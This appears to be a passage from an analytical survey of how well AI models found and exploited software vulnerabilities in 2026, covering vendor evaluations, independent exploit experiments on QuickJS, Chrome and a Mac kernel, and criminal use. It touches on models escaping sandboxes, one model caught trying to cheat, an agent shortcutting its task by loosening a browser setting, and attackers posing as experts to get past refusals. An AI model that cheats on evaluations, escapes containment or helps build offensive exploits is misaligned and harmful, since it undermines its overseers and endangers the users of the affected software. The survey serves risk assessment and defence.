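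Choosing the right flaw is also a skill, and Mythos Preview chose well consistently. But choosing well helps only if the model can then exploit the flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better without the two best flaws available. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that when those flaws were present, Sonnet recognized them as the best candidates, failed to turn them into primitives, and neglected the others.

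The newer models' scores come from the version of the test that includes the two easy flaws. Anthropic reported 221 working exploits for Mythos 5, and in the same round of testing Mythos Preview scored 70.8%, close to its first result. Anthropic later reported 245 for Mythos 5.1, a score of 98%. This shows that Mythos 5.1 is very reliable on flaws that suit it, but not whether it can finish exploits that start from the harder ones.

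Most of the weaker models' attempts failed between controlling the registers and running code. At that point an attacker can redirect the program but needs somewhere useful to send it, which fits the view that runtime state is the hard part. It could also mean that most of these flaws offer no good way to continue. Mythos Preview fell from 86% to 5% when only the flaws changed, which suggests that the flaw matters at least as much as the model.

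### Thousands of entry points

The Firefox test supplies the model with crashes, but in another test Anthropic gives it only an entry point, a small program that feeds input to one part of an open-source project from Google's OSS-Fuzz service. The model has to find a flaw and exploit it as far as it can. Anthropic grades the worst crash the model produces on five tiers, from a basic crash (tier 1) to a control-flow hijack (tier 5), in which the attacker controls which code runs next.

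Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand projects. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes in the lowest two tiers and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the lowest two tiers, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten hijacks, all on fully patched software. Ten in 7,000 is a low rate, but many of the entry points may not lead to an exploitable flaw. A hijack also falls short of a working exploit, because the attacker's code has not yet run.

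Anthropic later narrowed the test to about 830 entry points in 228 projects, all with inputs known to cause a crash. The builds were fully patched, and the models received no hints about particular flaws. This table combines the results Anthropic published with Mythos 5 and with Mythos 5.1.

| Model | Any memory-safety crash | Write primitive or better | Control-flow hijacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 18.2% | 0 |
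| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | – | 4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 31.1% | 12 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 32.4% | 13 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | – | 17 |

Apart from Opus 4.8, the models caused crashes about equally often, but Mythos 5.1 hijacked 17 targets and Opus 5 only 4. Anthropic says Opus 5 improved at identifying vulnerabilities but is "substantially behind Mythos 5" at exploiting them. The gap between 13 and 17 hijacks could easily be chance, but the gap between 4 and 17 probably isn't. The models' success at finding flaws in this ordinary software did not match their success at exploiting them, and the same was true of GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 on compiled programs.

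Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, which the company says is better at discovering vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

### Flaws that Mythos Preview could not exploit

Carlini and colleagues state that Mythos Preview can find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser when a user asks it to. They also describe several flaws that it found but could not exploit, and these failures are more informative about its limits.

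One flaw was in a virtual machine monitor, the program that isolates virtual machines running on the same computer. It let a virtual machine write into the host's memory. This was enough to crash the host, but the model did not produce a working exploit.

Another group of flaws was in the Linux kernel, and many of them could be reached over a network. After several thousand scans of the code, the model had not exploited any of these, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layered defenses. But when it started from an ordinary user account on the machine, the model gained full control in nearly a dozen cases by chaining two to four flaws. In one chain, it used the first flaw to find where the kernel was in memory, the second to read an important data structure, and the third to write to a block of memory that the kernel had already freed.

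The model did better at local attacks than at remote ones. This would be expected if it depends on observing the target to handle runtime state, because local attackers can observe more. But remote attackers can also reach much less of the kernel's code, which may explain part of the difference.

The kernel work also includes one of the few success rates in this kind of testing. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model judged 40 potentially exploitable and wrote a working exploit for more than half of those. On ExploitGym, the same model solved only 12 of 193 kernel tasks, even with the defenses off. The tests differ in several ways, most importantly because the model chose its own flaws in the first test and could combine them with others. Carlini and colleagues describe two exploits in detail. They expect that recompiling the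 kernel with different settings would break the exploits, which also need a permission that most hardened machines deny to ordinary users.

Remembering published work may have helped the model in a few of these cases, since it referred to existing walkthroughs. Carlini and colleagues argue that it wrote equally sophisticated exploits for zero-days, but most of those flaws were still unpatched, and the researchers could not publish the exploits.

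### How much people helped

The zero-day that Carlini and colleagues describe most fully is a 17-year-old stack overflow in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers. The bug gave complete control of a file server to anyone who could reach it over the network. The model worked without human help after the initial request. The exploit depended on facts about the particular server, which the model found a way to get from the server itself instead of guessing among about four billion possibilities.

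People helped more with the browser exploits. For several browsers, Mythos Preview found the flaws, built the read and write primitives and chained them without help. Anthropic's researchers then worked with the model to make the exploits more serious. In one case, they joined its exploit to a sandbox escape and an exploit against the operating system, so that a web page could write to the kernel. Because experts helped build the full chain, only its first part is evidence of what the model can do alone.

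Defenses also stopped the model in tests by others. Anthropic reports that in an outside partner's test, an early version of Mythos Preview found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the model and others like it helped the company fix an unprecedented number of hidden security bugs. Some of Firefox's layered defenses still stopped the model, including where human researchers had once gotten through.

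### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, rates a model's cybersecurity ability Critical if the model can find zero-days and develop working exploits of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention. A model also meets the threshold if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new attack strategy and carry it out from start to finish against hardened targets.

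On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had reached this level. By the time it launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, OpenAI had concluded that the model had reached it.

Part of the evidence came from long runs against real products, supervised by OpenAI's own security experts. The experts could set the goal, provide source code, builds and common tools such as debuggers, watch for unsafe behavior, and check the results. OpenAI did not allow them to share expert knowledge or influence the direction of the research, so they could not point the agent at promising code, suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends, as people do in ordinary AI-assisted research. Astra ran at a very high reasoning setting with web access and could use up to 64 subagents, additional copies of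 the model that work on parts of the task.

In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown flaws and chain them into an exploit that ran code outside the sandbox. The experts then discovered that the build they had supplied lacked some of the public version's defenses. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the stable release, which took 12 more hours. OpenAI writes that the finished chain ran commands on the computer when the browser opened an HTML file. This goes a stage further than ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Firefox 147 test, none of which includes a browser's outer sandbox.

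The browser result depends on the second success, because an attacker would have to defeat the release that people use. Astra adapted its exploit much faster than it had built the original. Agents had also been much faster when they moved *Aftershock*'s Android exploits to other kernels, but Astra's new target had extra defenses.

In the kernel test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI has given two different accounts of how. According to its system card, Astra found several unknown flaws and used one of them to complete the exploit. Elsewhere, OpenAI wrote that the model combined multiple flaws into a chain. The result is serious either way, but a chain would show more ability to track a changing kernel over many steps.

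If all 64 subagents ran for the full 41 hours, they would have done about 2,600 hours of agent work on the browser. The actual figure may be much lower, but it is still far more than ExploitGym's original two hours per task. Runs this long also give an agent time to recover from the bad plans and misread evidence that caused many attempts at the contest puzzles to fail.

The first condition refers to many systems, but OpenAI describes success against two, so its rating also relies on benchmarks and on tests by others. Some later outside evidence bears on the second condition. On December 1, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor had broken into a simulated company network that had passed a security design review and had no planted route in. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had no active defenders. This is only indirect evidence about exploit writing,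 because taking over a network can involve much besides memory corruption.

Anthropic sorts its models on a different scale, whose upper tier includes developing novel offensive capabilities. In September, it wrote that it had "yet to see novel offensive capability" from its models. This is consistent with the exploit results, because a model can attack new flaws with old techniques. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview did this, and that most human attackers do the same.

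### Sandbox Bench and FrontierCyber

OpenAI also built Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software it uses internally to contain programs. The model receives the source code and has to capture a protected flag. All but one of the flaws are zero-days.

| Type of target | Challenges | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtimes, which execute other programs | 5 | 4 | 1 |
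| Parsers, which read file formats | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| Egress proxies, which filter outgoing traffic | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 22 | 10 | 1 |

The overall gap is too large to put down to luck. But OpenAI points out that its security doesn't depend on these runtimes, since containers, the operating system and virtual machines surround them. An attacker who defeats a runtime still faces further barriers, as does one who can run code in V8's test shell.

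Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber abilities, ran a much broader evaluation called FrontierCyber. Its 226 challenges use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, and each has a goal that a program can verify. Irregular grouped them by expected difficulty. Astra solved 86 (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%).

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
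| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Expected difficulty predicted the results poorly. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The failure on all seven Elite challenges is not strong evidence of a ceiling. If Astra had a 35% chance of solving each one, independently of the others, it would fail all seven about one time in 20.

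Not every success involved memory corruption. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found a mistake in the permission rules that let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Astra also found a memory-corruption flaw in the latest release of a widely used open-source database and exploited it to run code with the database server's privileges. An attacker would need only network access to the server. Astra ran code through another memory-corruption flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, so an attack on an ordinary installation would also need a sandbox escape.

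Irregular concludes that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

### Different meanings of "hardened"

OpenAI reports that Astra compromised a hardened browser and a hardened kernel, while Irregular saw no success against a fully hardened target. Both can be true, since each company uses "hardened" somewhat differently.

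Carlini and colleagues write that the exploits they discuss work on the "fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled". In the FreeBSD case, this meant all the defenses FreeBSD had, which did not include two of the most common. The compiler had put no stack canary in the vulnerable function, and the kernel did not randomize its load address. OpenAI uses "hardened" for widely deployed products with strong security, but the browser build it initially tested lacked some of the usual protections.

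Astra succeeded against an up-to-date phone and the latest release of a database, so Irregular seems to use "fully hardened" to mean more than fully patched. Judging by the browser case, the term probably means that every layer of defense is on and the attacker has to get through all of them.

The targets and the effort spent on them may also differ. Neither company names its browser, so Irregular may never have tested Astra on the one it broke in OpenAI's test. Irregular ran its evaluations without public internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents could search the web. Irregular's test also had 226 challenges, so each probably received far less effort than OpenAI spent on a single browser.

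A single verified success proves that an attack is possible, even if many other attempts fail. If OpenAI's exploit worked on the stable release as described, Astra can defeat a shipped browser with its sandbox on. Irregular's results are better evidence of how often such attacks succeed across many targets with less effort spent on each. Together, the results suggest that in September 2026 Astra could fully compromise a well-defended product, but not yet routinely.

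### What outsiders can check

These tests measure whether a model can do the whole job, from finding a flaw to exploiting it, which benchmarks can't measure. In ExploitBench and ExploitGym, someone has already chosen the flaw and prepared the environment. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra had to choose where to look, recognize which flaws were useful, and get through defenses that the browser's makers had designed to work together.

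These tests lack a full record of failures. OpenAI says its experts supervised several long evaluations, and it describes two successes. Success against two targets out of two would show much greater reliability in Astra than success against two out of ten. Carlini and colleagues also describe selected cases, though they report thousands of unsuccessful scans of the Linux kernel. Without a full count of failures, readers can learn what a model has done but not how often it would succeed.

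The companies withhold most technical details because many people may still be running vulnerable software. That is a good reason, but it leaves outsiders unable to check important points, such as which defenses were on, whether an exploit works every time or once in 20 tries, and how much of each chain relied on memory corruption. The most useful missing detail for judging runtime reasoning is how each exploit dealt with hidden addresses. An exploit that leaks an address from a browser with all defenses on is much stronger evidence of such reasoning than one that works only when the memory layout happens to be favorable.

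Carlini and colleagues printed cryptographic hashes for some of their unpublished reports and exploits. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and confirm that the document existed in April 2026 and hasn't changed since. As they acknowledge, the hash doesn't show what the document contains, and the document could even be empty. Readers can judge an exploit only after its release, ideally by running it on the vulnerable version of the software.

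Before reporting flaws, Anthropic had security contractors review 198 of the model's reports. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. This supports the claim that the model finds serious flaws, but doesn't establish that it can exploit them.

The companies also stand to gain from impressive results, because a model that breaks into browsers attracts attention and security customers. But the Critical rating required OpenAI to add safeguards even for its internal use of Astra, which gave the company a reason not to exaggerate. Irregular's tests are useful partly because a separate company reported both the successes and the limits, although it worked with OpenAI on the evaluation and also withheld the details of the flaws.

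## Independent case reports and evidence from real attacks

Outsiders can check Heelan's January 2026 experiment on the JavaScript interpreter QuickJS, unlike most of the tests that AI developers run on real software. He published the code for his tests, a technical write-up and everything the agents produced.

### Forty exploits for one flaw

The flaw was a zero-day that another of Heelan's agents had found, so neither of the models he tested could have seen an exploit for it during training. According to *Anamnesis*, the documentation for his code, each agent started with a report on the flaw and an input that triggered it. The experiment therefore tests exploit writing, not the search for flaws.

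Heelan set six scenarios with different defenses, restrictions and goals, such as opening a command shell or writing a file. Agents running GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 produced more than 40 distinct exploits, all for the same flaw. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Each agent had ten runs, so "solved" seems to mean at least one run succeeded, a looser standard than ExploitGym's single attempt.

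Both models used the source code, a debugger, and trial and error to turn the flaw into primitives for reading and changing any part of the program's memory. An outside assessment, heise online's *AI and Security*, notes that the agents had no human help during the runs and that Heelan checked the results rigorously. He caught one of the models trying to cheat.

Two of the restrictions test runtime reasoning directly. In one, the agent had to assume that it didn't know the state of the heap at the start of the exploit. The same problem arises with the document viewer's update notice. Heelan's 2018 search method avoided it by assuming a known starting heap.

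The other restriction banned hardcoded offsets, the fixed distances in memory that an agent can usually measure on its own copy of the program. The exploit instead had to work out what it needed from the victim's memory while running. GPT-5.2 succeeded under both restrictions, so it could do more than copy measurements from its own machine. The flaw did make this easier, because it let the exploit read any address and so search memory for what it needed.

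In the hardest scenario, the exploit had to write a chosen text to a chosen file. The defenses included ASLR, non-executable memory, control-flow integrity, a protected second copy of the return addresses, and a sandbox that prevented the program from starting a shell. Heelan had also removed every function that QuickJS normally uses to reach files or the operating system. GPT-5.2 solved this in just over three hours for about $50, or closer to $150 counting the other agents Heelan ran in parallel. The run used 50 million tokens, so it would have counted as a failure under his usual limit of 30 million.

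Heelan cautions that QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and is at most a tenth as complex. Heelan also notes that the agents used known gaps in the defenses, as human exploit writers usually do, rather than breaking any defense in a new way. However, Heelan had not seen GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest scenario written down anywhere.

### Chrome, with less help each time

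The first caveat soon mattered less, because other researchers tried the same thing on Chrome. *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* (2026) describes a week in April when Mohan Pedhapati, chief technology officer of the security company Hacktron, worked with Claude Opus 4.6. He chose Chrome 138, which was nine major versions out of date, because the chat app Discord still contained it. Many desktop apps bundle an old copy of Chrome, so flaws that Google has fixed in the browser remain in the apps.

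Pedhapati ran the browser without its outer sandbox, because Discord's main window doesn't use one, but left the V8 heap sandbox on. The finished exploit opened the computer's calculator, a common harmless way to demonstrate code execution. To attack a real Discord user, an attacker would also need a flaw in Discord's website to deliver the exploit.

Pedhapati was involved for about 20 hours. He never used the debugger or explained how V8 works, but he ended unproductive sessions and made the two most important choices. After 27 failed approaches in 22 sessions, he assigned the model a flaw instead of letting it choose one. Building a primitive from that flaw, which had no public exploit, took about a day. He then picked a published bypass for the V8 heap sandbox and had the model combine it with the primitive. In ExploitBench, the newer Opus 4.7 never got past that sandbox. The difference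 may be due to Pedhapati's choice of bypass, the much larger budget, or both.

His list of the model's recurring mistakes is more useful than the exploit itself for judging whether reasoning about the running program is the hard part. The model had access to a debugger, but it kept guessing offsets and memory layouts until he told it to check them. It also lost track of which approaches had failed, rarely recovered after getting stuck, and once changed a setting so that a web page could run commands without any exploit.

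About three months later, Pedhapati's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* described a test of newer models on Chrome 149, a recent version. He gave them V8's source code and asked them to search its security fixes for flaws they could exploit. The table compares these runs with the one from April.

| Model | Chrome version | Tokens | Cost | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 138 | 2.33 billion | $2,283 | Ran its own code |
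| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 149 | 2.10 billion | $1,597 | Ran its own code |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Medium | 149 | 0.43 billion | – | Leaked addresses |
| Grok 4.5 | 149 | 0.46 billion | – | Leaked addresses |

Sol Ultra finished in three days with what Pedhapati calls limited nudges. It gave most of the work to 74 subagents. Unlike Opus 4.6, it usually tested an assumption before building on it, and it went back and tried another idea when the evidence contradicted the first.

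The two models that failed got stuck at the V8 heap sandbox, as most models had in ExploitBench. They could leak addresses but could not read and write freely outside the sandbox. Pedhapati stopped them because he saw no progress, after each had used about a fifth as many tokens as Sol Ultra eventually did. This makes the comparison uneven, though he may well have been right that they were stuck.

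Pedhapati concludes that with enough computing power and a stronger model, exploit development is "largely a solved problem". One successful run is weak evidence for that. None of the steps he lists escapes Chrome's outer sandbox, so the sandbox was presumably disabled again. Hacktron also has a partnership with OpenAI, so it is a less independent judge of an OpenAI model.

In October, another security company, XBOW, went further, taking six days to link three flaws into an exploit that started in Chrome and ran code on Windows, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). Google has fixed all three flaws. The outlet describes the work as AI-assisted, so the case is evidence of what experts and a publicly available model can do together.

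The security company Calif also built a Chrome exploit from five flaws with AI assistance. It took three months of part-time work, from the first discovery in March 2026 to a reliable exploit in early June. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* credits Gemini, Claude and Codex with a large share of the work. At one point, ASLR stopped the team because they could read memory in one of Chrome's processes only as pixel colors, and didn't know how to turn these back into exact bytes. Claude pointed them to a theorem about computer arithmetic that solved the problem. This helped with the address leak, the stage where hidden state matters most, but Claude did it by knowing some mathematics, without having to predict anything about memory.

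### Five days on a Mac kernel

Calif had also built the first public memory-corruption exploit for the kernel of a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. Memory Integrity Enforcement, Apple's version of memory tagging, protects that kernel. Calif then challenged others to rebuild the exploit from the same known flaws. Matt Suiche, a security researcher, used an agent running on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, to try.

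In *Calif MIE, Part I*, Suiche (2026) let the agent write its own account of the attempt. This calls for some caution because the agent is assessing its own work, although it cites crash reports and server logs for its main results. Suiche left the technical choices to the agent and acted more like a reviewer. For example, he told it when it had reached a dead end and suggested that it look at the crash logs. This was real help, because agents often fail to notice dead ends.

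In 43 hours of active work over five days, the agent never gained full control of the machine, but it built a primitive that could write a small value to a chosen address and confirmed in three ways that it worked. It also found a limited way to read kernel memory. It worked out how far the kernel's code had moved in memory on nine boots, and confirmed each answer with a write. It twice used the write primitive to change a setting that governs which programs the system trusts, and the system became unstable.

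The obstacle was finding the address of an object that the exploit places in memory, which it has to do each time the machine starts. The exploit uses a leak that reveals the leftover contents of freed memory. On a busy computer, those contents would often include useful pointers, but the agent did most of its work on a virtual machine where little else was running, so the leak usually returned empty memory.

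The agent spent two days on this problem, which it had partly caused. One of its own tools had been clearing out useful leftover data just before the leak. After the agent fixed that, the leak still worked only by chance. The agent spent too long looking for a rule that would make it work every time, when it could have restarted the machine until the leak succeeded. If the leak works on one boot in 20, that takes 20 boots on average.

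This is the clearest published case of runtime state stopping an agent. The agent understood the flaw, had working primitives, and knew which address it needed, but it could neither predict the address from the code nor observe it on demand. The failure may be partly due to the virtual machine, because on a real Mac the agent might have been able to get the address fairly often.

The agent claims that the remaining work to gain full control is "real but boring" and requires no new insight, but this is untested. By its own account, it would still have to win a race condition and then get around the protected memory that holds users' privileges, using a write primitive poorly suited to the task.

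The attempt also provides little evidence about memory tagging, because the obstacles the agent describes are mainly randomized addresses, cryptographically signed pointers and write-protected memory. Kimi K3 got further here than in CyberBinGym, where it exploited nothing, but here it had days to work and a flaw that people had already shown to be exploitable.

### What criminals and spies have used

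In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit held by criminals that Google believes was developed with AI. The exploit let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login step in a web-based tool for managing computers. The flaw was an exception the tool's developer had written that wrongly trusted certain requests, not memory corruption. Google's analysts think language models are good at spotting this kind of mistake because they can compare what a developer seems to have intended with what the code does.

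An exploit for such a flaw needs almost no runtime state, so it is the kind of web attack that retr0reg thought would suit models.

Google has high confidence that the criminals used AI, based on the script's many tutorial-style comments and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. The criminals had planned to use the exploit on a large scale. Google reported the flaw to the tool's makers and says this may have prevented the attack. The criminals' own errors probably also hindered the attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

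Google's later reports also concern other kinds of attack. In September, Google described a group that used AI agents to steal thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. The group had broken into the victim's cloud systems before it set up the agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

In November, Google reported the first attack system it had seen that wrote and launched exploits with no person involved. Whenever the makers of a popular web application released a patch, the system compared the old and new code, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). The flaws were N-days, meaning a patch already existed. Google suspects that attackers may find this more efficient than hunting for zero-days, since the model can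 use the patch to locate the flaw.

The same report covers attacks on PaperCut print servers. Attackers had used two flaws as zero-days in late August. Security researchers then used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably relied on AI-written exploits hit hundreds of organizations. Riley doesn't describe these flaws as memory corruption.

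The closest thing to memory corruption in Google's reports is research by hacking groups. In the May report, a group Google calls UNC2814 told Gemini to act as an expert on the security of C and C++ programs, then asked for help finding flaws in routers that would let an outsider run code. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known vulnerabilities and check proof-of-concept exploits. Some groups also set up deliberately vulnerable systems to practice on, which would give their agents the kind of feedback that helped in Heelan's experiment. Google doesn't report that any of this led to a working memory-corruption exploit.

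As of early December 2026, no confirmed case has turned up of attackers using an AI-built memory-corruption exploit against a real victim, though such an attack may have happened.

### Why attackers may not need memory corruption

AI finds quite different types of flaw from those that attackers use. *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, an analysis by the security vendor Securin, compares three groups of vulnerabilities. A flaw is "weaponized" if someone has turned it into a usable attack. In an injection flaw, a program runs part of an attacker's input as commands, such as a query to its database.

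| Type of flaw | Found by AI | All flaws in 2026 | Weaponized in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption | 57.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Injection | 3.8% | 20.1% | 24.3% |

Memory corruption's share of the weaponized flaws is half its share of all flaws. One explanation is that these exploits are hard to write, for people as well as models. Another is that attackers have no reason to bother when easier flaws are available. The older estimate was higher, at 60 to 70% of the bugs caught in real attacks, probably because it counts zero-days in phones and browsers, which are a small part of all attacks.

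The costs support the same conclusion. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* reports that the firm Searchlight Cyber had Sol Ultra search the code of WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites. The model found an injection flaw and turned it into full control of the server for about $25. Hacktron's Chrome exploit cost about 64 times as much with the same model, even though it started from flaws that Google had already fixed and did not escape the outer sandbox. Each figure comes from a single run.

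In mid-2026, The Next Web reported that Oracle had patched 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier, and that Microsoft had credited AI for its own record month of patches. But when the security firm VulnCheck looked for attacks that used flaws discovered by AI, it did not find the expected surge.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both vulnerability discovery and exploitation. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that the analysis counted 22 zero-day exploits in August, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. A single month can be unusual, and the count doesn't separate memory corruption from other flaws or show which exploits AI helped to write.

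Markovic also reports a large number of AI-written exploits that don't work, although the people posting them claim they do. An exploit published after a patch is therefore weak evidence until someone has run it.

### What the public record leaves out

Researchers publish successes more often than failures, and the companies behind several of these cases sell security services. Suiche's report is unusual because it describes at length an attempt that fell short. If ten other teams had spent $2,000 on Chrome without producing a working exploit, few people would have heard about it. Heelan has asked AI developers to report how many tokens they used attacking a hard target and how many exploits resulted, even if none did.

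Attackers don't publish their tools, so analysts see them mainly by accident. Google learned about the automated patch system because its operator had left a server exposed to the internet. Analysts could tell that AI had written the criminals' login exploit from its comments, which the criminals could have deleted in seconds.

AI's role in a memory-corruption exploit would probably be harder to detect. The victim may have only a crash report or a damaged file, which would look much the same whether a person or a model wrote the exploit. Google also says today's attack agents are noisy and easy to detect, so quieter agents could be missing from its reports.

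Access rules may also create a gap between what models can do and what attackers do with them. For example, GPT-6 Astra refused at launch to write even a proof of concept. OpenAI planned to loosen the rules within weeks for defenders in its Daybreak program, so they could check whether flaws are real and analyze malware.

Restrictions on security work vary by model. Techzine notes that people can use GPT-5.6 Sol for such work fairly freely, unlike Anthropic's Fable 5. Through Daybreak, OpenAI also offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for exploit development and advanced security research, which beats the ordinary Sol on ExploitGym. The restrictions also affect legitimate work. According to Suiche's agent, the Mac project would have ended at the first crash log on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

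Attackers have ways around these rules. Google has seen them pose as security experts to get past a model's refusals, and buy access through middlemen who register accounts in bulk. The automated patch system was connected to several leading commercial models and to models running on the attackers' own machines, where no company's filters apply.
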